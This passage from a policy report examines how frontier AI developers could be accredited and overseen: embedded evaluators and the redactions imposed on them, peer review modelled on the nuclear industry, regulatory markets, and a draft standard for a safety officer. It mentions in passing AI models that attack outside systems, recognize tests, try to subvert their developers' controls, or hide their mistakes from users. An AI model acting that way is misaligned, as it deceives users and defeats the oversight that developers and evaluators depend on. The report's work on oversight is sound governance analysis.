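The reply also depends on other executives having written statements of their duties. In a British bank, the chief executive, the finance chief and the heads of large business lines all have such statements, so it is harder to push the blame onto the risk officer. Anthropic's 2025 legislative proposal and ARI's blueprint each call for one named officer. If a company wrote down that officer's duties but not those of its head of research, the officer would be much more exposed to blame than a British risk officer.

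## Could a standards body accredit frontier AI developers?

A standards body could probably find people able to inspect frontier AI developers, because outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Getting the companies to act on the results would be harder. An accreditor needs expert assessors who don't work for the company's rivals, access to evidence, income that doesn't depend on leniency, outside oversight, and the power to impose a sanction that does real harm to a company. AI developers still decide what evaluators can see, and no private body can impose a sanction they need to fear.

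### Too few companies for peer review

The ABA Council and the LCME review each school by sending visitors from other schools. The Council accredits 197 law schools and fully reviews each about every ten years, so it visits roughly 20 a year. Even if a school competes closely with 30 others for students and professors, more than 160 can supply visitors without a direct stake in the result.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate is rough, since the same article claims that no existing model has reached the law's computing threshold, which would mean the law covers no companies. Either way, the number is small, and most of these companies compete directly.

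Suppose five developers were each visited every year by a team with members from two of the other companies. There are 20 ways to pair a reviewing company with a reviewed one, and the visits would cover ten of them a year, so every company could have reviewed every other after two years. Law schools have 38,612 such pairs, and the Council would need more than 300 years to cover them if each visit drew on six schools.

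A developer that wrote a harsh report on a rival could therefore expect that rival to review it soon afterward. Some companies would go easy on each other, and others might exaggerate a problem to delay a competitor's launch. Reviewers would also see training methods that companies keep secret. If rivals decided together whether one of them could release a product, they would risk an antitrust suit like the one against the bar association.

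### How nuclear operators review each other

The American nuclear industry has made peer review work with a few dozen companies at most. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American operator belongs to it. INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. Its teams combine permanent staff with engineers and managers on loan from other plants, and they grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives at their meetings, where an executive with a badly run plant has to face the others.

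The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

Even so, INPO has struggled when a company ignored it. It repeatedly criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then blamed the company's senior management in a blunt letter, and the chief executive soon retired. Joseph Rees, who tells this story in his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that the industry's self-regulation depends on the NRC's power in the background.

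Rees's title refers to the operators' shared interest in safety, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share some of this interest. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, people worried about the whole industry. But nuclear operators have mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they lose little by teaching each other, while AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. AI developers also have no regulator like the NRC behind them, because no American agency licenses them.

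INPO's permanent staff may be the easiest part of its model to copy. An AI accreditor could employ professional assessors and borrow specialists from universities, so it wouldn't need reviewers from rival companies.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Professional assessors for AI already exist, and in 2026 they began to get much closer to the development work. Until recently, they usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Models can also sometimes recognize a test, so good behavior during one is less reassuring.

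In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI.

In October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess, and it named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, gets the deepest access. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

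OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the two companies' arrangements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risk assessments and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
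| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitoring is planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some |

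These visits are longer than an accreditor's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's visit lasts six weeks, starting in early December.

Neither Transluce nor Apollo has the access that Altman promised. The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and decides on any request for more access. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's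 internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rule on contacts matters more than the lack of Slack access, because an employee who thinks a safety test was rigged is unlikely to tell an outsider if the company will hear about the conversation first. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which makes an outright refusal embarrassing, but readers still won't know what the employee said.

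OpenAI's terms for outside assessors have improved a good deal in a year. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications before release. OpenAI's sample contract treated even its own terms as confidential. Transluce and Apollo can now publish their terms and explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI turned down.

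Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and the fact that it invited them voluntarily, but argued that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. Both the praise and the criticism seem right. The shortfall would matter less if the assessors had a right to enter that OpenAI couldn't withdraw.

### What happens when a company can redact the report?

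METR's first big report from inside Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

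METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, and faster competitors could make AI more dangerous. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning on an important question, so they have to trust its judgment.

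For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it described in October limited redactions to preset categories. The assessment began two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied.

Despite redaction, METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger of AI taking over AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a finding is useful because it gives the company's safety officer an outside opinion to cite when arguing with colleagues.

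Accreditors also keep much of what they learn about a school confidential. Unlike METR, though, an accreditor writes the confidentiality rules and decides whether to accredit the school. METR can publish a disagreement, but Anthropic doesn't have to act on it.

The terms at OpenAI may help the company's directors more than the public. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can also take disputes over access to the committee. That gives the committee a source of safety information besides OpenAI's executives.

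Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of a risk report, but it had not yet done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An accreditor would review every company on a schedule, so nobody inside a company would have to make the awkward request for an audit.

METR has tried something closer to that. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning. Four of the most important developers accepted a common assessment at the same time, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to set up an accreditor. But they took part voluntarily, and any of them could decline the next assessment.

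### Who pays the assessors, and who writes the test?

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its report on AI research, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI either. This protects them from one pressure, but they need other donors. A permanent accreditor would need a larger and steadier income.

If the 197 law schools whose fees support the ABA Council all paid the same amount, each would supply about 0.5% of the budget, and the Council could manage without any one of them. If five AI developers funded an accreditor equally, each would supply 20%. An AI accreditor would therefore be much safer with a mandatory levy or an endowment, so that no company could cut its budget after a bad review.

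An evaluator can be tied to a developer by more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that it has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The point about authority is the strongest because it would apply even to an evaluator with no social ties to Anthropic. The social ties exist partly because few people understand the subject. An accreditor could keep people off reviews that involve their friends, and OpenAI's program already has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

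Goodfire is a harder case. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Even if Goodfire's work is excellent, an accreditor shouldn't rely on a firm that the developer under review might buy.

The companies also write many of the rules they are assessed under. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish. A short delay makes sense for a security flaw, but less so for a finding that the company misled people. Anthropic has rewritten the thresholds in its own policy. According to The Next Web, its threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that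 could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but law schools can't rewrite the ABA standards before an accreditation visit.

It isn't clear that anyone could write better standards yet. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If she is right, anyone who certified a model as safe would be claiming more than they could know.

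An accreditor could start with how a company is run, which it can assess without solving alignment. It can establish who can stop a training run, whether that person has ever done so, and whether anyone overruled them. Law and medical school accreditors do similar work when they check a school's procedures and the dean's authority.

### Which existing body could take the job?

None of the existing organizations has everything an accreditor needs. The evaluators come closest on expertise, but METR has been wary of the role. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight.

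ISO/IEC 42001 offers the most conventional route. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published this standard for managing AI within an organization in December 2023. Independent certification firms audit a company's policies and routines, usually on a three-year cycle with yearly checks. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The standard requires top management to assign responsibilities for AI, and a safety officer could cite this requirement to argue for clear powers. But it applies to any organization that builds or uses AI, so it sets no limits on dangerous capabilities. The company also pays its auditor and can hire a different one next time.

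In Europe, JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally accepts a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. However, the committee mainly writes standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and it missed its original deadline in 2025. It also doesn't inspect companies.

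The Frontier Model Forum looks most like INPO on paper. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes technical guidance and helps its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It doesn't grade them, and it would find it hard to start doing so because it depends on a few companies for its money. The forum could become much more useful if its members let independent staff inspect them and show the results to all the members' chief executives.

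The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has government expertise and has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, but it is part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* later reported that it was getting a new director. An accreditor could use CAISI's tests without giving the administration control over accreditation decisions.

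The most immediately useful standard may be AEF-1, from a small group called the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. If a company offers less, an evaluator can point to the shared minimum. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, which was a little overstated if AEF-1 counts. However, nobody yet requires developers to meet it.

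### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a larger role for private bodies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licenses of those that failed.

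This has a clear advantage over today's embedded assessments because a company could change its regulator but couldn't go without one. It would also let the government focus on supervising a few regulators, which takes fewer experts than inspecting every model.

The obvious criticism is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings proved very risky. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this. But governments can measure accident rates for self-driving cars much more easily than the chance of a rare catastrophe. If the government can't tell whether a regulator is good or just lucky, regulators will compete mostly on low prices and friendly service.

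Bova, Di Stefano and Han tested the incentives with a mathematical model in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They found that paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior can backfire, because companies learn to adjust their behavior to how hard the regulators look, which gives the regulators less reason to improve. They recommend paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. The government would still need to find out what the regulators missed.

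The small number of developers is also a problem. If three regulators competed for five customers, each would be under strong pressure not to lose one. A single accreditor with guaranteed funding would be under less pressure to please developers, but it would also have less reason to improve.

In 2025, California considered a related proposal, Senate Bill 813, which would have let the state designate private organizations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Supporters now usually call such certifiers independent verification organizations. The bill did not pass that year. Unlike in the regulatory market, certification would have been voluntary, much as it is in Ball's framework, so the developers most in need of inspection could have stayed out.

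### What would make a developer comply?

Government purchasing could provide some leverage quickly, because an agency can put a condition in a contract without a new licensing law. But the sums are modest for the largest developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if OpenAI received the full amount in one year, it would equal about 0.5% of the company's annualized revenue as of August 2026.

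Private customers could have more influence together. Brookings predicts that safety reports and governance procedures will become normal expectations in purchasing, fundraising and acquisitions. A bank might refuse to buy a model from an unaccredited developer, just as some companies already insist on security certificates. But customers also want the most capable model, and many would probably buy it even if its developer were unaccredited.

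Insurance puts pressure on nuclear plant operators because they need coverage and share an insurer that considers INPO's grades. But frontier AI developers can often bear ordinary losses themselves, and insurers have little history for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The worst losses could also exceed what any insurer could pay. A law requiring developers to carry insurance would increase the pressure, but insurers would still need good assessors, which accreditation is supposed to provide.

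Protection from lawsuits, the reward in Ball's framework, could be worth more to a developer. But if the accreditor is too lenient, people harmed by an accredited developer's model could lose their chance of compensation, and the developer would have less reason to fix the model. A weaker version would let a developer use its accreditation as evidence of reasonable care without blocking the lawsuit. Neither version would have much effect on a model that a developer used only internally, unless an incident there harmed outsiders who could sue.

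Licensing is the closest match for the power that state courts and medical boards give accreditors. If only accredited companies could train or release the most capable models, losing accreditation would stop the business. A legislature would have to create that requirement, and would reasonably ask who could overrule the accreditor and how a company could appeal. It would also have to decide what happens to a model that millions of people already use. Withdrawing a law school's accreditation is disruptive even when its students have time to finish elsewhere.

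A state could start with a smaller step. California's SB 53 already requires developers to explain how their safety frameworks draw on national and international standards and use outside assessments. The state could name an accreditor's standards in that rule and require companies to publish the results of the accreditor's visits. The accreditor couldn't stop a model, but developers could no longer choose their assessors or refuse them entry. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

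## What would such a rule for a safety officer say, and would it hold?

A rule for a safety officer could take most of its clauses from the dean standards, but it would also have to give the officer one power that no dean has. The officer should be able to pause a model, and only the governing board should be able to lift the pause, in writing. Such a rule would work fairly well against a rushed launch or an empty post, but much less well against a board that always sides with the chief executive.

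### A model standard

The model standard below is original to this report, and no standards body, government or company has adopted it. Clauses 1 to 8 adapt the rules for deans, and clauses 9 to 11 add provisions those rules lack. "The officer" means the responsible safety officer, and "the board" means the developer's governing board.

| Clause | Draft wording | Evidence an assessor would ask for |
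|---|---|---|
| 1. Full-time service | The developer must employ one named officer who has no other job there and does not run research, products or sales. | Contract; three months of the officer's calendar |
| 2. Authority | A document approved by the board must let the officer pause any training run, internal use or release of a frontier model. A qualified deputy has the same power when the officer is away. | Position description; log of every pause |
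| 3. Access | The officer reports to the board, meets it without management at least four times a year, and can call a meeting within 48 hours. | Dates and attendance lists; any request the board refused |
| 4. Resources | The board sets the officer's budget, staff and computing power each year. The officer's pay must not depend on sales, launches or the share price. | Amounts requested, approved and delivered; pay agreement |
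| 5. Selection | The board appoints an officer with experience of assessing AI risks, after a director has heard the safety staff's views in confidence. | One-page summary of experience; the director's notes |
| 6. Security after leaving | An officer removed for any reason except proven misconduct receives a year's salary and may always speak to the standards body. | Contract; payments to former officers; interviews with them |
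| 7. Interim officers | The post may lack a permanent holder for 90 days, however many people fill in. Interims must meet the experience test in clause 5. After 90 days, the developer may not start a frontier training run or release a new frontier model. | Table of every holder, with dates |
| 8. All sites | The officer answers for safety at every site and subsidiary that trains, tests or runs frontier models. The safety lead at each one reports to the officer. | Organizational charts; job descriptions |
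| 9. Notice before removal | The developer must give the standards body and the officer written reasons 30 days before removing the officer. It may suspend an officer suspected of misconduct at once. | Notice; the officer's reply; board minutes |
| 10. Overruling | Only the board can lift a pause, after hearing the officer or deputy. It must first vote and record its reasons. The pause continues even if the officer leaves. | Time of the vote, compared with the time work resumed |
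| 11. Exceptions | The standards body may suspend one of clauses 1 to 8 for up to 90 days, renewable once, if an emergency outside the developer's control makes that clause impractical. The developer must apply first. | Application; decision; progress reports |

Clause 1 would already cause trouble at Anthropic if Jared Kaplan is still both its Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer.

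Several kinds of evidence come from the forms of Canada's medical accreditor, CACMS, which asks for appointment letters, a one-page summary of the dean's qualifications, and a table of everyone who has held certain senior posts in the past three academic years, including associate deans and department chairs but not the dean. The table shows which holders were interim and when their predecessors left. A similar table for a safety officer would be one of the most useful documents an assessor could get, because the dates are easy to check against payroll records.

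The pay rule in clause 4 makes a general idea from medical school accreditation easier to check. Under Element 5.3 of the LCME's standards, a school must not let "financial or other influences" compromise its educational mission. An assessor would struggle to prove that money had influenced a safety officer but could easily find out whether the officer gets a bonus when a model launches. An officer who already owns shares in the company would still have a financial interest in its success.

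Accreditors already ask for warning of other changes. The LCME asks a medical school to notify it before enlarging the entering class by a total of 10% or 15 students, whichever is smaller, since the school's last full review. Under the ABA's 2019-20 standards, a law school needs the Council's agreement before it merges, opens a branch or makes any of 15 other major changes, but dismissing the dean is not one of them. Clause 9 requires only notice of a dismissal. A standards body that could block a dismissal would share the blame for keeping a bad officer, and the dispute could last as long as Germany's dispute over a data protection officer did.

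Clause 11 is closer to the Council's rule on variances than to its exception for deans. In the 2019-20 text, a variance for extraordinary circumstances may last only as long as those circumstances are expected to last. The Council can extend it once if the circumstances persist and are beyond the school's control. It can also require regular reports while the variance is in effect.

For example, Boston College's law school asked during the pandemic to exceed the limit on credits earned through distance learning. In the ABA's *Decision of the Council of the Section of Legal Education* (2020), the Council granted a variance for one academic year and kept the right to end it early if the pandemic subsided before the spring semester. It also reminded the school that every other standard still applied.

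### An objection a week before release

Suppose a developer is a week from releasing a model when the safety officer reads new test results in which the model hid its mistakes from users. The officer pauses the release. The chief executive thinks the tests were unrealistic and worries that a rival will launch first.

Under clause 10, the chief executive can't lift the pause. The board has to hear the officer, vote and write down its reasons. It could do that in an afternoon, so the release might still happen on time. Firing the officer wouldn't help the chief executive, because clause 9 requires 30 days' notice. Suspending the officer for alleged misconduct wouldn't help either, since the pause would stay in force until the board voted.

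The board is the weak point because its directors may know little about the model beyond what the chief executive tells them. They could also record a reason as vague as "we judged the risk acceptable". An assessor could criticize that reason, but probably only months after the release.

After a few years, the standards body could still use the written record to compare the officer's objections and the board's reasons with what went wrong. It could then see whether the officer often raised false alarms or the board often ignored good warnings.

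An assessor should also ask why the objection came so late. Clause 2 covers training and internal use, so the officer had earlier chances to step in. The research team may have held back the results, which would be a failure of access, or the officer may have seen them and hesitated, which would raise doubts about the officer.

### An "extraordinary" appointment

In the second case, the officer resigns and the board wants to appoint the chief executive's former head of sales, who has never assessed an AI model. The directors say fierce competition makes the circumstances extraordinary. If the rule had the same exception clause as Standard 203, the board could accept its own argument, as the University of Kentucky did. Under clause 11, the board has to apply to the standards body before making the appointment.

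The standards body should refuse, but not because every developer faces competition. Every law school faced the pandemic, and the Council was still right to make an exception for Boston College. The better questions are whether the emergency makes this particular clause impractical and when the emergency will end. Closed classrooms made it very hard to limit distance learning, and the Council could set an end date. Competition doesn't stop a board from hiring someone who understands how to test models, and nobody expects it to end.

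The board might then try to appoint the former head of sales as interim officer. Clause 7 prevents this by applying the same experience test to interim officers. Without that test, a friendly interim officer would have 90 days to let a risky model through.

The draft is weaker against an ally with a good résumé. Safety staff could tell a director that the candidate gives in under pressure, and the board could still appoint that person. Letting the standards body reject candidates, as British regulators can, would close this gap. It would also slow appointments and give an outside body much more power over a company's senior staff.

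### A post that stays vacant

In the third case, the officer leaves and the developer keeps putting off hiring a replacement. Gaps like this are common in leadership posts. According to ABA Journal's *New deans led nearly one-quarter of law schools in 2025*, 45 of the 197 accredited schools had a new dean that year. An AALS database lists 25 interim law deans, some of whom started in mid-2024.

The ABA Council's two-year limit for interim deans may be tolerable at a law school, where courses and students change slowly, but it is far too long for an AI developer, whose models could become much more capable before a permanent officer is responsible for their safety.

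One way to estimate how much more capable one AI model is than another is to compare their *time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. AI agents are usually several times faster than people, so the horizon indicates how hard a task they can do, not how long they work on it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

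*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about a hundredfold during a single interim officer's two years in the post (24/3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2<sup>6.7</sup> ≈ 100).

| Time without a permanent officer | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
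|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks (traditional British limit for unapproved stand-ins) | 0.8 | 1.7 times |
| 90 days (clause 7) | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 270 days (clause 7 with an exception, renewed once) | 2.5 | 5.5 times |
| 2 years (ABA limit for an interim dean) | 6.7 | About 100 times |

These figures extrapolate a recent trend, which could slow down or speed up. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tried different ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put growth over two years between about 67 and 170 times. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR's human testers were stronger on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time by more than 10%.

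A hundredfold longer horizon also doesn't make a model a hundred times more useful or dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and Naam argues that the gap is growing.

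The argument for a shorter limit holds despite these doubts. Even if horizons doubled only every 7.2 months, they would grow tenfold in two years, and the officer's tests and safeguards would probably need replacing well before then.

A practical argument for allowing more than 90 days is that a search can take longer. Kentucky's standard schedule for finding a dean takes 119 to 187 business days, or about six to nine months, according to the slides DiPaola showed the trustees. A developer that starts a full search only when its officer resigns could easily miss the deadline, so Clause 7 makes it sensible to keep a deputy qualified to take over. A developer that missed the deadline could still sell and repair its existing models, so customers wouldn't suddenly lose service.

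This deadline would also strengthen an officer's threat to resign, since the developer would have only 90 days to find a replacement. An officer could abuse that, but the risk would be small for a developer with a good deputy.

### Would it only produce paperwork?

A developer could meet much of this standard on paper while ignoring its officer. It could write a good position description and schedule four board meetings a year, but make clear in private that a pause would end the officer's career.

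Assessors should spend most of their time on past decisions. They could pick three recent models and separately ask the officer, the head of research and a junior tester who could have stopped each one. If their answers differ, the officer's authority probably isn't clear in practice. An officer may have real authority without ever having paused anything, because teams may fix problems before a pause is needed. But assessors should be able to find cases where the officer changed a plan.

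Secrecy could get in the way of this. METR's report on Anthropic included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. An assessor of the safety officer's position should publish a similar table. It should need fewer redactions, because a record of who overruled whom helps competitors much less than details of how a company trains its models.

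Even careful assessors would miss some pressure, because someone who wants to keep a job, or hopes for a better one, may never mention a private warning.

### What if the officer is wrong?

Relying on one officer creates a single point of failure. The officer might be ill, overworked, too friendly with the research team or mistaken. The deputy in clause 2 can fill in when the officer is absent, and confidential interviews with safety staff may reveal an officer who avoids conflict. Neither would reliably catch a danger that the officer and deputy both misunderstand.

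The developer should therefore keep its other checks. The chief executive and heads of research should still be responsible for the risks they create, and putting their duties in writing would make it harder to scapegoat the officer. Employees should be able to reach the board without going through the officer. Above all, nobody should treat the officer's silence as proof that a model is safe.

The officer can order a pause but not a release, and the board can lift the pause as soon as it has voted. Another objection, that the standard gives one unelected person a veto over an important technology, therefore overstates the officer's power. Chief executives are also unelected, and they already make decisions of this size.

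Still, a pause could do harm by delaying a medical tool or a fix for a security flaw, and an officer worried about being blamed for a disaster might pause too often. The 48-hour route to the board in clause 3 should keep most bad pauses short. If the board repeatedly finds an officer's objections unreasonable, it can replace the officer after giving notice.

People who worry about AI risk may have the opposite complaint, that a board chosen by shareholders shouldn't have the last word on a danger to the public. They have a good point, but giving the last word to someone outside the company would take a law, not a voluntary standard.

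### A committee or the chief executive's signature

A safety committee would bring in more kinds of expertise and could keep working when one member left. A chief executive would also find it harder to win approval by pressuring a single person. But responsibility is less clear when a group decides, and a committee is only as independent as the person who picks its members. OpenAI's chief executive chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group that Caputo described.

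Alternatively, a rule could require the chief executive to certify personally that the developer follows its safety rules. American law has required something similar for company accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, with criminal penalties for executives who knowingly certify false reports. Certification puts responsibility on the person with the most power, much as aviation law does with an accountable manager. However, accountants have detailed rules for what a company's accounts must show. There are no comparable rules for deciding whether an AI model is safe, so a chief executive could sign in good faith and be wrong.

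The three approaches perform differently on the test cases.

| Case | Officer under the model standard | Safety committee | Chief executive's certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection a week before release | Officer pauses the model and the board decides | Works only if the committee can meet quickly and has the power to pause | Nobody gains the power to object |
| Unqualified ally | Fails the experience test | One weak member does less harm, unless the chief executive picks them all | Doesn't arise |
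| Vacant post | New work stops after 90 days | Other members carry on | Rare, since companies seldom go long without a chief executive |

The committee does best when someone leaves, but the officer has a clear advantage in the first case, which is probably the most important. A committee of specialists could still advise the officer without taking over the power to pause.

Certification would be more useful as an addition than as a replacement. Once a year, the chief executive could certify that the officer received the promised staff and computing power, that the log of pauses is complete, and that nobody resumed paused work before the board voted. A chief executive can find out whether these statements are true, and an assessor can check them. Enforcement would still require a standards body with leverage over developers, and no such body exists yet.
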